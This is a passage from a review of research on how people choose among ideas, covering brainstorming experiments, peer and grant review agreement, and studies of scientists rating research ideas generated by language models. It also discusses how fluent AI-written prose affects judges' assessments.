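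The finding that students chose no better than chance depends heavily on how their choices were judged. A rater scored the ideas for originality and feasibility, but nobody measured whether the chosen ideas would have fixed the problems the students complained about, and the students may have been quite good at choosing ideas that would. Similarly, a laboratory head who ignores a novel idea because it doesn't serve the group's current project would look just as unskilled if judged on novelty.

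The feasibility scores are also open to question. Rietzschel's example of an unfeasible idea is making all course books available digitally, which many universities have since largely done. A student who chose that idea in the early 2000s would have scored lower for it.

Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2009) concluded in *After the brainstorm* that organisations need the right selection criteria as well as creative ideas. The evidence supports this, but the instructions changed the students' choices and not their preferences. In the experiment with 50 ideas, those who had picked creative ideas were less satisfied with their selection than those who had picked the best ones (3.8 against 4.3 out of 5). A committee that chooses original ideas because a form asks for them may drop those ideas later, when it has to spend money on them.

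### Studies in which people chose well

Silvia (2008), in *Discernment and Creativity*, found much better judgement. He had 226 university students do four tasks that called for many different answers, such as listing unusual uses for an object, and then pick their most creative answers. Their picks agreed strongly with judges' scores. People high in openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination, were the most discerning. Silvia asked for creative answers and scored creativity, so his students and judges were looking for the same thing, unlike those in most of Rietzschel's experiments.

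Ritter, van Baaren and Dijksterhuis (2012), in *Creativity*, looked for conditions under which people choose better. They asked 112 students for ways to make waiting at a cash desk more bearable. One group started listing ideas at once, another first thought about the problem for two minutes, and a third first spent two minutes clicking on circles on a screen. Everyone then had two minutes to list ideas and afterwards picked their most creative one. Three trained raters also picked the most creative idea on each list, and a student's choice counted as correct if at least two raters had picked the same idea. The students who clicked on circles chose correctly significantly more often than the other two groups, although their ideas were no more creative on average. A second experiment with 68 students and a different problem gave the same result, and the distracted students were also better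 at picking their least creative idea.

Ritter and colleagues attribute the advantage to unconscious thought, in which the mind keeps working on a problem while attention is elsewhere. That explanation is doubtful because the distraction came before the students had written any ideas, so they couldn't have been weighing up the finished list unconsciously. The broader effect hasn't held up well either. In *On Making the Right Choice*, Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) had 399 people choose between products with or without distraction and found no benefit from distraction. Ritter's students also had only four to eight ideas each, so their task was much closer to picking a favourite than to searching a pool.

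Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative Highwire*, asked 339 people who worked in circus arts to predict how well new acts would do with audiences, then measured the acts' success with 13,248 audience members instead of relying on expert ratings. People who created acts predicted the success of other people's novel acts better than managers did, but they had no such advantage with their own acts. A laboratory experiment suggested that creators judge better because their role involves both generating and evaluating ideas, while managers only evaluate them. If that is right, researchers who stop generating ideas and only choose among a machine's may gradually become worse at choosing.

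### Wanting creativity and turning it down

Rietzschel's students had to be pushed towards original ideas, and Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2012), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, proposed a reason. Novel ideas bring uncertainty about whether they will work and how others will react, so people who want to reduce uncertainty may dislike them without admitting it. In the first of two experiments, the researchers made some of the 73 participants uncertain by telling them that a lottery would decide whether they received extra pay. Everyone then took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they paired words about creativity or practicality with pleasant or unpleasant words. The two groups gave equally positive opinions of creativity when asked directly, but on the test the uncertain group associated unpleasant words more strongly with creativity than with practicality.

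In the second experiment, 140 people wrote a short essay arguing either that a problem has only one correct solution or that it has several. Arguing for a single solution was meant to make people less tolerant of uncertainty. They then rated an idea for a running shoe that adjusts the thickness of its fabric to keep the foot cool and prevent blisters. People who had argued for a single solution showed more of the implicit bias and rated the shoe as less creative. This suggests that the bias affects whether people recognise a creative idea, as well as whether they want it.

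Neither experiment involved choosing from a pool, and researchers disagree about how well implicit association tests predict behaviour. The explanation fits another result better. Blair and Mumford (2007), in *Errors in Idea Evaluation*, gave people 72 ideas and asked them either to fund every idea that deserved it or to fund exactly five. Those who had to pick five chose fewer original ideas. When only a few ideas can be funded, an uncertain idea has to displace a safe one, as in a laboratory that can afford only two or three projects.

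### Scientists judging papers

Experts choosing research differ greatly from students choosing ways to improve their own courses. The largest experiments on expert agreement come from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a major machine learning conference. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 39%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

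*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, when the conference was several times larger. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and the paper estimates that about half the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviews again. It also suggests that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. This matters for choosing three ideas out of 200, which is far more selective than accepting one paper in four.

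Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, followed up on the 2014 papers. They estimated that about half the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective, meaning that it reflected the reviewer and not the paper. If so, one reviewer's score can't have a correlation above about 0.71 with the opinion that reviewers share, which may itself be wrong. Scores had no correlation with citations about seven years later among the accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among the rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

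By the selection formula, those reviewers would be useful for screening but much less useful for picking the top few. They could also read the results of the work, which made their job easier than that of Si and colleagues' reviewers, who saw only proposals and whose agreement was close to chance.

### Scientists judging grant applications

Grant applications are closer to research ideas, since most of the work hasn't happened yet. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 real cancer research applications. Reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. Their written comments didn't agree either, and reviewers who listed similar numbers of weaknesses gave different scores.

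*Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) found that review panels judge grants better than chance. Among more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The pattern held after adjusting for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution, so the panels weren't just rewarding well-known applicants.

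The two findings can both be true. The NIH had eventually funded all 25 of the applications in Pier's study, so they were probably much alike in quality, and reviewers agree less when applications differ less. The grants Li and Agha studied had a much wider range of scores. When Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same NIH data for only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, the scores were a poor guide to how productive a grant would be. Li and Agha also used the score of a whole panel, which averages out some of the differences between reviewers, while Pier and colleagues compared individual reviewers.

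The NIH results cover only funded projects because nobody knows what the rejected applications would have achieved, as with ideas that a laboratory turns down. A panel could rank the funded projects well and still reject the best proposals, for example because it dislikes novelty.

Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016) designed the grant experiment in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* to separate such preferences from the quality of the proposals. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 expert evaluators at a leading medical school, which gave 2,130 evaluations of 150 proposals. The same proposal went to evaluators who were close to its subject and to others who were far from it, so the researchers could tell that closeness itself lowered the scores. The evaluators also gave highly novel proposals lower scores, which may reflect a bias or a correct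 judgment that very novel projects fail more often, but the researchers didn't follow the projects to find out.

### From these pools to AI pools

The ideas in the brainstorming studies were unlike a language model's proposals. They were short phrases, such as "Teach courses in smaller groups", which a student could grasp at a glance. Their wording presumably also varied with the writer's care and fluency, so readers may have been able to infer something about an idea from how it was written. A model's proposals each run to a page or more and are all written with much the same polish, so readers have to do more work to find out what a proposal claims and can infer less from its wording.

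The pools in these brainstorming experiments were also small. The largest had 50 ideas, which every student could read in the 15 minutes allowed. Students who choose badly from 50 short ideas seem unlikely to do better with several hundred long ones, but none of these experiments tested that. Researchers might choose better than the students did, because they know more about their field than students know about how a psychology department works, and they have more reason to care about the choice.

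Attachment to one's own ideas matters less than one might expect. People in these studies mostly judged their own ideas, and they wouldn't have that attachment to a machine's. But Rietzschel's students did no better with other people's lists unless he asked for creative ideas. Berg's circus creators judged others' acts better than managers did, which is some reason for optimism about active researchers. However, circus creators can see how an audience reacts within minutes, while experiments take longer to give results.

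The effect of the instruction is probably the most useful finding for AI pools, because it is easy to apply. Judges asked for the "best" ideas weigh the criteria in ways they don't state, so asking for one named quality at a time gives clearer answers. However, the students' success at finding original ideas doesn't show whether they could have found the ideas that would work.

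## Scientists judging AI-generated research ideas

The brainstorming students and the grant reviewers judged ideas that people had written. Two large studies have since asked working researchers to judge ideas written by language models. Si and colleagues ran the first large test in 2024, with 79 reviewers from language technology. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, surveyed thousands of scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Both studies relied on expert opinion and did not check whether the ideas worked, though Si's group did so in its follow-up.

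### How the Stanford experiment worked

Si and colleagues limited the experiment to new ways of prompting language models, because a student can carry out such projects with little computing hardware. They set seven topics, including mathematics, coding and reducing social bias. They recruited 49 researchers, each of whom chose a topic and wrote one idea within ten days. Each writer earned $300, and the writers of the five best-scored ideas earned another $1,000 each. For every human idea, the AI system generated one on the same topic.

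Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, did most of the work of generating and ranking the ideas. It searched for up to 120 papers on each topic before writing the 4,000 short ideas, then expanded each of the 200 or so distinct ones into a proposal with a method, an experiment plan, worked examples and a fallback plan. It ranked the proposals in a five-round tournament, comparing proposals with similar scores in each round and giving a point to the better one. The top proposals became the experiment's "AI ideas".

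Even the figure of 200 distinct ideas is generous, because the software treated two ideas as duplicates only if their similarity was above 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1. One idea, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting", has a model imagine several experts at once and report each one's answer and confidence. The most similar idea in the pool, "Quantum Superposition Prompting", has a model produce several interpretations at once and weight each by its probability. Their similarity was 0.77, so the software would have kept both.

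For a third set of ideas, which the paper calls "AI Ideas + Human Rerank", first author Chenglei Si chose 49 of the AI's proposals by hand. Reviewers judged all three sets without being told who had written each idea. A language model had rewritten the human ideas in the same format as the AI's, and Si had checked that it preserved their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human ideas from the AI's were right half the time, no better than guessing, although the AI's proposals were still about 30% longer.

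Most of the reviewers (63 of 79) were PhD students, and 72 had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. Each reviewed two to seven ideas on topics they had picked, and each idea had two to four reviewers. They wrote 298 reviews, and in 80 of these they linked to existing papers to argue that an idea wasn't new. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas | Claude's top picks | Si's picks from Claude's ideas |
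|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Reviewers rated both Claude's top picks and Si's picks from the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. On the overall score, Claude's picks were no better than the human ideas. Si's picks were better in some analyses, but in others the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

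The human ideas were a modest baseline. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their ideas specifically for the experiment, and on average the writers ranked their ideas in the top 43% of those they had worked on, or roughly typical.

### The machine's picks against a person's

Claude and Si chose AI ideas from the same pool, so comparing their two sets is the most useful comparison for studying selection. According to the paper, 17 of the 49 ideas are in both sets, although its table of topics adds up to 18. Two random draws from pools of 200 would have shared only about two ideas, so Si and Claude agreed far more often than chance, assuming that Si chose without consulting Claude's ranking.

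Si's picks scored 0.49 higher overall than Claude's. Si and colleagues tested each set against the human ideas but not against each other. The rough test below uses their published averages and standard deviations but is not theirs. With one score per idea, Si's picks averaged 5.32 (standard deviation 1.24) and Claude's averaged 4.83 (standard deviation 1.34). The standard error of the difference is √(1.24²/49 + 1.34²/49), or 0.26. The difference is 1.88 times its standard error, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Treating each review as a data point lowers this to about 4%, but it also treats several reviews of the same idea as independent.

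Both versions ignore the overlap between the two AI sets. The three sets have 337 reviews between them, 39 more than the reviewers wrote, because reviews of the shared ideas count towards both AI sets. The shared ideas don't contribute to the difference between those sets, which comes entirely from the 31 or so ideas unique to each. Among those ideas the gap is about 0.77, with a standard error of 0.33 if their scores vary as much as the full sets' do. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

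This is borderline evidence that Si chose better than Claude. The overall score was one of five that the reviewers gave, and multiplying 2% by five to allow for this gives 10%. Si's picks were also ahead on the other four scores, but only by 0.09 to 0.27 when each idea counts once.

Even if the gap is real, it comes from one person, Si, who had helped design the review form and so knew what the reviewers would look for. Si had also expected before the experiment that AI would beat the human writers, and so had reason to want good machine ideas. Another researcher might have done worse than Claude. Si probably skimmed, since reading all of the roughly 1,400 proposals at the reviewers' pace would have taken about 740 hours.

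The experiment also lacked a set of ideas drawn at random from the pool, so its results don't show how much either selector improved on chance. Claude's ranking might have been useless and Si's only slightly better, or both might have been good. A random set of 49 ideas would have cost roughly $2,700 in reviewers' fees at the study's rates, and it would have tested selection much more directly than the comparison with human writers.

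### What one reviewer's score is worth

Si and colleagues fitted a statistical model that can be used to estimate r, the judge's skill in the selection formula, measured against the reviewers' shared opinion. The total variance of a single overall score is about 3.2. Differences between ideas account for 0.26 of this, and differences in how generously reviewers grade account for 1.07. If one person reads the whole pool, their generosity raises every score equally and doesn't affect the ranking. That leaves a variance of roughly 2.2, of which differences between ideas make up 12%. The estimate of r is the square root of 12%, or about 0.35.

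If scores follow a bell curve, the 56.1% agreement in the same study implies a correlation of about 0.12 between the scores of two halves of the reviewers, which again gives an r of about 0.35. But the variance of 0.26 has a standard error of 0.15, so r could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.5. The estimate also covers only ideas that had already passed a selection. Ideas in the unfiltered pool presumably differed more, which would make r higher.

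Reviewers agree more about finished papers than about proposals. By the same measure as the 56.1%, earlier work found 66.0% agreement in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, and Si and colleagues calculated 71.9% for papers about language models submitted in 2024 to ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Bao and colleagues used a different measure on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer's scores favored the same paper 61.0% of the time, which corresponds to an r of about 0.58 under the bell-curve assumptions. Reviewers therefore seem to learn much less from a proposal than from the finished paper, as one would expect when the results don't exist yet.

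At r = 0.35, other reviewers should rate the top-scored of 200 ideas about one standard deviation above the pool's average. If the reviewers share a mistaken view, the idea will be less good than they rate it.

### What the reviewers rewarded

The overall score correlated most strongly with excitement, followed by novelty (0.725) and expected effectiveness (0.642). It had almost no correlation with feasibility, perhaps because most ideas were feasible enough, with scores averaging above 6 out of 10.

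The reviewers found the human ideas well grounded in existing work but often incremental, such as an existing technique with one step added. One reviewer wrote, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work." They complained that the AI-generated ideas were vague about how to carry out a step or proposed testing a method on unsuitable data. Some relied on abilities that models lack, and one required retraining a model with 176 billion parameters, which few academic groups can afford.

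Vague proposals are hard to judge. One reviewer couldn't say whether an idea was fit for a conference or journal because it had too little detail. A vague proposal can also look better than it is, since a reader who likes the premise may fill in the missing steps with sensible ones.

### Asking authors about extensions of their own papers

Bao and colleagues turned to the scientists who know a research question best, those who had recently written papers on it. They collected 121,640 preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before peer review, from servers for biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each paper, a language model extracted the hypotheses and separately summarized the background and the unsolved puzzle. Bao and colleagues give the example of group loans, in which every member is responsible if one defaults. The puzzle is why people repay these loans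 more reliably than individual ones, and the author's hypothesis is that members watch and pressure each other.

Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the background and the puzzle, without seeing the author's answer. They ranged from small open models to OpenAI's o3, and all predate 2026. Software discarded any summary with a sentence too similar to the author's hypothesis. Each author received five of the resulting ideas, chosen to be as different from each other as possible.

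Authors first had to pass a short test of the rating criteria. They then rated each idea from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and the probability that it was true. After seeing all five ideas, they said how likely they would be to study each one for a new paper. Bao and colleagues call this favourability of adoption. It is close to committing to an idea, though nobody had to follow through.

The survey went to 112,101 scientists. About 6% (6,749) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings. Respondents closely resembled non-respondents in career length, publications, citations and earlier use of AI, and weighting the results to correct for small differences changed almost nothing. But the weights can't correct for attitudes to AI. Scientists who dislike it, or are especially keen on it, may have been more or less likely to answer, and the researchers received strong messages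 of both kinds.

Every model also proposed null hypotheses, such as "group size has no effect on repayment", less often than the human authors did, and choosing more carefully can't recover ideas that are missing from the pool. Models that reason through intermediate steps before answering produced more varied ideas than the others, but they too proposed null hypotheses less often than the human authors. A scientist who wants to test whether a popular effect exists at all may have to come up with that idea without AI.

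### Comparing each scientist's ratings with their own average

Some people give high marks to everything. Suppose one scientist rates five ideas 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 for probability and says yes to most, while another rates five ideas 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 and says no to most. Pooling their responses would suggest that probability matters a lot, even if neither scientist cared about it when choosing among their own five.

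Bao and colleagues avoid this by splitting every rating into the scientist's average and the distance from that average. In simplified form, their model is

willingness = constant + a × (rating − scientist's average) + b × scientist's average + other factors

The coefficient a shows how much more willing a scientist is to study an idea that they rated one point above their usual rating. The idea with a 9 from the first scientist and the idea with a 4 from the second are both 1.2 points above their rater's average, so a has the same effect on both predictions. The coefficient b accounts for how generously each scientist rates ideas in general. Economists call this separation the Mundlak approach. The model uses it for each of the three ratings and for the similarity between the AI idea and the author's own hypothesis. Software measures that similarity on a scale where identical texts score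 1 and paraphrases of the same hypothesis usually score above 0.82.

| Difference between two ideas that one scientist rated | Change in willingness to study the idea |
|---|---|
| 1 point higher on probability | +0.31 |
| 1 point higher on feasibility | +0.13 |
| 1 point higher on novelty | +0.12 |
| 0.1 more similar to the scientist's own hypothesis | +0.13 |

Bao and colleagues call similarity the strongest single driver of adoption, but their published coefficients don't support this because they are in different units. The similarity coefficient of 1.28 is for a full unit of similarity, while the others are per point on a nine-point scale. An idea would have to be about 0.24 more similar to gain as much as it would from one extra point on probability. Whether that is a large step depends on how much similarity varies among an author's five ideas.

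For each extra 0.1 of similarity, scientists also rated an idea 0.34 points likelier to be true and 0.23 points more feasible, but 0.32 points less novel (the published coefficients, per 1.0 of similarity, are 3.42, 2.29 and −3.15). Multiplying each of these differences by its coefficient in the table gives a combined gain in willingness of about 0.10 for every 0.1 of similarity, on top of the 0.13 that the ratings don't explain. The ratings therefore account for a little under half of the preference for familiar ideas.

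### Is the preference for familiar ideas a bias?

The preference is a bias only if it is stronger than resemblance justifies, and there are good reasons to think that an idea resembling the author's hypothesis is more likely to be true. The authors had finished their papers and knew their results. Most published papers report positive findings, and Bao and colleagues found no null claim in about three quarters of abstracts in medicine and social science. An author is right to call an AI idea probable if it resembles a hypothesis that the author has already tested and confirmed.

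Familiar ideas may also be easier for the author's laboratory to test. A group that studies loan repayment already has the data and contacts to test another idea about peer pressure, but would need new ones to test an idea about borrowers' stress hormones. This could explain some of the preference for familiar ideas that remains after accounting for the ratings.

The remaining 0.13 looks more like attachment, because the probability rating should already reflect any belief that familiar ideas are more likely to be true. However, a whole number from 1 to 9 records a belief only roughly, so similarity may still capture part of that belief. The willingness question was also ambiguous, because it asked how likely the scientist was to study the idea but added that the answer could reflect the idea's overall quality. A scientist who had already confirmed a hypothesis would probably not study it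 again for a new paper, but might well rate its quality highly.

In Boudreau and colleagues' grant experiment, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. This need not contradict the survey, because the two studies measured different kinds of closeness. In the experiment, a specialist in microfinance is close to every proposal about microfinance, including those that contradict the specialist's views, and knows the usual flaws of such work. In the survey, all five ideas were on the author's own question and differed in how far they agreed with the author's answer. A researcher could be hard on proposals in their own field and still prefer the ones that agree with their views.

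To settle the matter, someone would have to test a random sample of the AI ideas, including the ones their authors disliked, in laboratories with no stake in the result. If familiar ideas succeed more often by as much as the authors expect, the preference for them is sound. The expected difference is small. On the probability scale, 5 is an even chance, so if the ends stand for certainty, one point is worth about 12 percentage points. Ideas 0.2 apart in similarity would then differ by roughly 8 or 9 percentage points in their chance of being true. Detecting a gap that small would take more than 500 tested ideas in each group, far more than any study has attempted.

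Two cheaper studies could narrow the question. In one, specialists who haven't published on the puzzle would rate the same ideas. If they also thought that the ideas close to the author's hypothesis were more likely to be true, the author's attachment to it couldn't be the explanation, though a whole field can be wrong. In the other, researchers would collect ratings from scientists who have registered a hypothesis but not yet seen their data.

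Even when scientists have good reason to prefer ideas close to their own, choosing such ideas from an AI-generated pool gains them little, because they might have had those ideas anyway. If a laboratory uses a model to find things it would have missed, its members should give less weight to resemblance to their own work than the odds of success alone would suggest.

### Senior scientists and social scientists

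Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI ideas. Willingness was 0.16 lower for the most cited scientist in a field than for the least cited, about the same difference as half a point on the probability rating. Two other measures of seniority, publications per year and career length, had smaller effects in the same direction. Seniority didn't affect how people rated the ideas' novelty, feasibility or probability. Senior researchers may have more projects of their own competing for their time, though the survey had no question about this.

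Most of this effect comes from social science. When Bao and colleagues allowed the effect to vary by field, the drop from the least to the most cited scientist was 0.51 in social science, 0.12 in medicine and 0.07 or less in chemistry and biology. They conclude that senior scientists are more sceptical in every field, but outside social science the difference is too small to have much influence on which ideas a laboratory picks.

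They also argue that social scientists' scepticism is justified, because the AI ideas in social science got the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. But those same social scientists gave the ratings, and they might rate any idea more harshly. Having them rate human-written hypotheses too would show whether the models are worse at social science or social scientists are stricter raters.

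### Why novelty counted for more in one study

Bao and colleagues say that scientists discount novelty, though the scientists they studied did give it a positive weight, about two fifths of the weight they gave to an idea's probability of being true. The Stanford reviewers in Si and colleagues' study seem to have given more weight to novelty than to expected effectiveness, the closest measure in that study to the probability of being true. Si and colleagues published correlations but no coefficients, so the weights have to be calculated from the correlations. With excitement left out because it has no counterpart in Bao and colleagues' study, the weights on the overall score, measured in standard deviations, are 0.57 for novelty, 0.43 for expected effectiveness and 0.03 for feasibility.

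The two groups were answering different questions. The Stanford form defined most of the overall scale in terms of acceptance at a major AI conference, which requires new work. A reviewer who marks down a sound but unoriginal idea on that scale is predicting the conference's decision correctly. The surveyed authors were saying what they would study themselves, which could take them months.

The two studies also defined novelty differently. The Stanford reviewers compared an idea with all existing papers, and the form encouraged them to search for similar work. In the survey, novelty was how far an idea went beyond the background summary of the author's own paper. An idea could therefore score highly by departing from the author's question, which would give the author less reason to pursue it.

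The type of research probably matters as well. If a new prompting method fails, a student loses a month or two, and the proposals had to include a fallback plan. A failed experiment in biology can be a much larger loss. The weight on probability in the survey also differed by field, at 0.27 in social science and 0.33 in biology and medicine. Bao and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion in fields where failure is expensive, which is plausible.

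The weight on probability is still odd, because an idea rated 9 on the survey's scale is highly likely to be true even without a test, so testing it would teach the scientist little. Scientists who wanted to learn as much as possible would prefer ideas nearer the middle of the scale. The model fits a straight line, so it can't show whether willingness rose with probability only up to a point and then fell. It also can't show that the probability rating caused the willingness, since the same person gave both within 15 minutes and may have rated an idea they liked higher on everything.

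A third survey asked researchers only how interesting they found each idea. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024) describes SciMuse, a system that suggests personalised research ideas and possible collaborations. More than 100 leaders of research groups, in fields from the natural sciences to the humanities, rated over 4,400 of its ideas. SciMuse can use a map of how concepts are linked across 58 million papers to choose pairs of concepts for a model to combine. The leaders found ideas built from those pairs no more interesting than ideas that a GPT model wrote from paper titles alone. Their interest matters because they decide what their laboratories work on, but they may find an idea interesting without believing it or wanting to pursue it.

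None of the three surveys asked the same people more than one of these questions about the same ideas, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the question and how much from the field. An experiment could randomly assign reviewers to say whether a conference would accept an idea, whether it is likely to work, or whether they would give up their current project for it. If the three groups picked different ideas from the same pool, a laboratory would have to decide which question it wants answered before asking anyone to choose.

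## Fluent wording, source labels and long lists

Judges read research ideas as text, usually in a list and sometimes with a label naming the person or model that wrote each one. The wording, the label and the length of the list can all affect which ideas they choose without changing the ideas. These factors matter more when language models generate the ideas, because the proposals are fluent, machine-written and can number in the hundreds.

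### Easy reading and apparent quality

People tend to trust what they can read easily, an effect psychologists attribute to fluency. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often. This was a bias, because the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

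Good writing is less clear-cut, because it also helps readers see a text's merits. Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, took 30 papers by economics PhD students and had professional editors spend about six hours on each. The students checked that the edited versions kept their meaning. Each of 30 economists then judged five original and five edited papers, without knowing about the editing or seeing both versions of any paper. They rated the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations higher and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. Editing helped the worst-written papers most.

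The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, which is probably close to the pace at which a busy researcher reads a long list of proposals. It is unclear whether the editing misled them or helped them notice real strengths that the original wording hid. Feld and colleagues also mention a 1980 study in which better writing made experts rate papers less favourably, but it covered only four papers.

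An advantage of 0.2 standard deviations has a larger effect when people choose only the top-scored idea, because a small shift in a bell curve makes a large difference at its far end. If half of a pool of 200 ideas gets this advantage from its wording and the two halves are equally good, the top-scored idea will come from the well-worded half about 63% of the time.

### Why polish tells readers less than it did

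Before language models, writing a clear and detailed proposal took time and knowledge, so readers had some reason to treat good prose as a sign of care and competence. Economists call such a sign a costly signal. It works only while competent people can produce it more easily than others can.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models what happens when AI makes it easier to signal expertise. In the model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, the writer's expertise, a boost from AI and random noise. The reader sees only the total and wants to know the expertise. If AI gives everyone the same boost, the reader can allow for it and judge expertise as well as before. If it helps weak writers somewhat more, the pitches become more alike and experts are harder to spot. If it helps experts much more, they become easier to spot.

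In a study described by Columbia Business School, more than 1,100 people each wrote four job applications or startup pitches, two in their own field and two outside it, using ChatGPT for one of each pair. More than 800 evaluators then judged them. ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors about the writers' expertise by 4% to 9%, and the evaluators asked for more of the costlier kinds of evidence, such as background checks. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and the evaluators became more accurate.

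The loss is modest under the selection formula. In the model, average squared error is proportional to 1 − r², so a 4% to 9% increase in that error would lower a judge's r from 0.6 to between 0.58 and 0.55. Adding a second independent reader would more than make up for that.

Hiring data show a larger change. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online marketplace for freelance work that in April 2023 gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Employers couldn't see who had used it. After the launch, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer called the worker back fell by 52%, and it fell more among experienced employers. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. Some of this may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. Galdin and Silbert (2025),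 in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same marketplace to model what would happen if written applications carried no information about ability. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Ideas in an AI-generated pool are similarly polished, yet a reader who sees a tidy experiment plan may still assume that someone has thought the idea through. Employers could turn to reputation, but a machine's ideas have no authors with track records. Judges may therefore rely more on the remaining cues, including resemblance to their own work.

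Complex writing is already failing as a sign of quality in scientific papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. Among papers without signs of AI writing, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to reach a journal or conference. Among papers that seemed to be AI-assisted, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

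Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. But they rely on reviewers' and editors' judgments to show that the research was weak, so the prose didn't fool those readers. Such prose may fool more people in proposals, which have no results to check it against. The study also can't show cause and effect, and it detected AI use only from word patterns in abstracts.

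### Promotional words and AI help in grant proposals

Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, counted how often grant proposals used any of 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary". They searched the full text of 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, and 3,210 to the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation. At the foundation, one more promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding. The predicted chance of success ranged from 11% to 21% across the proposals, after adjustment for the applicant's record, the length and readability of the text, and other factors. The results for the US agencies were similar.

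These correlations don't show that promotional words help proposals win grants, because applicants with better ideas may describe them more enthusiastically. Proposals with more of these words also cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, and the funded ones led to papers in journals with higher average citations. Reviewers who responded to the words may therefore have been using a somewhat informative cue.

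In another experiment, Peng and colleagues replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms and left the rest of each proposal alone. A language model rated most of the edited proposals as sounding less positive than the originals. This was almost guaranteed, since the synonyms had been picked for being neutral. No reviewers took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether the words change funding decisions.

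In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) used word patterns to estimate how much of each abstract a language model had helped write in about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals, including rejected ones, from two US universities. When they compared proposals by the same investigator, those with high AI involvement (the 75th percentile) had a chance of NIH funding about 4 percentage points higher than those with low involvement (the 25th). They found no significant association at the NSF, though the smaller sample there could have hidden a modest one.

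Proposals with more AI involvement were also more similar to work that the same agency had funded the year before. To check whether wording alone explained this, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewritten abstracts were about as distinctive as the originals, so the similarity seems to come from the proposals' content.

The advantage at the NIH has at least three possible explanations. AI may have made the proposals clearer, it may have steered investigators towards the kind of project the NIH tends to fund, or investigators may have used it most on proposals that were already likely to be funded. Comparing each investigator only with themselves rules out the explanation that better scientists use more AI, but not these three. The NIH grants with more AI involvement produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but no detectable increase in highly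 cited ones. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) examined a far larger sample, 221,425 abstracts from the US and UK, but all of them had won funding, so they can't show whether AI affected anyone's chances.

### An experiment on wording alone

None of these studies had researchers judge the same research idea in different words. Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban came close in *AI is Misled by GenAI*. They reworded seven language models' answers to a test of unusual uses for everyday objects, making them less verbose while keeping the core ideas, but scored both versions with automated measures rather than human judges.

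An experimenter could write 50 research proposals in both a plain and a polished version, with the same claims and steps, and give each reviewer only one version of any proposal. Detecting an effect as large as the one in Feld and colleagues' experiment would take nearly 800 reviews. That could fall to about 540 if every reviewer judged equal numbers of plain and polished proposals, because differences in how generously people grade would cancel out. Even 540 is nearly twice as many reviews as the Stanford study collected.

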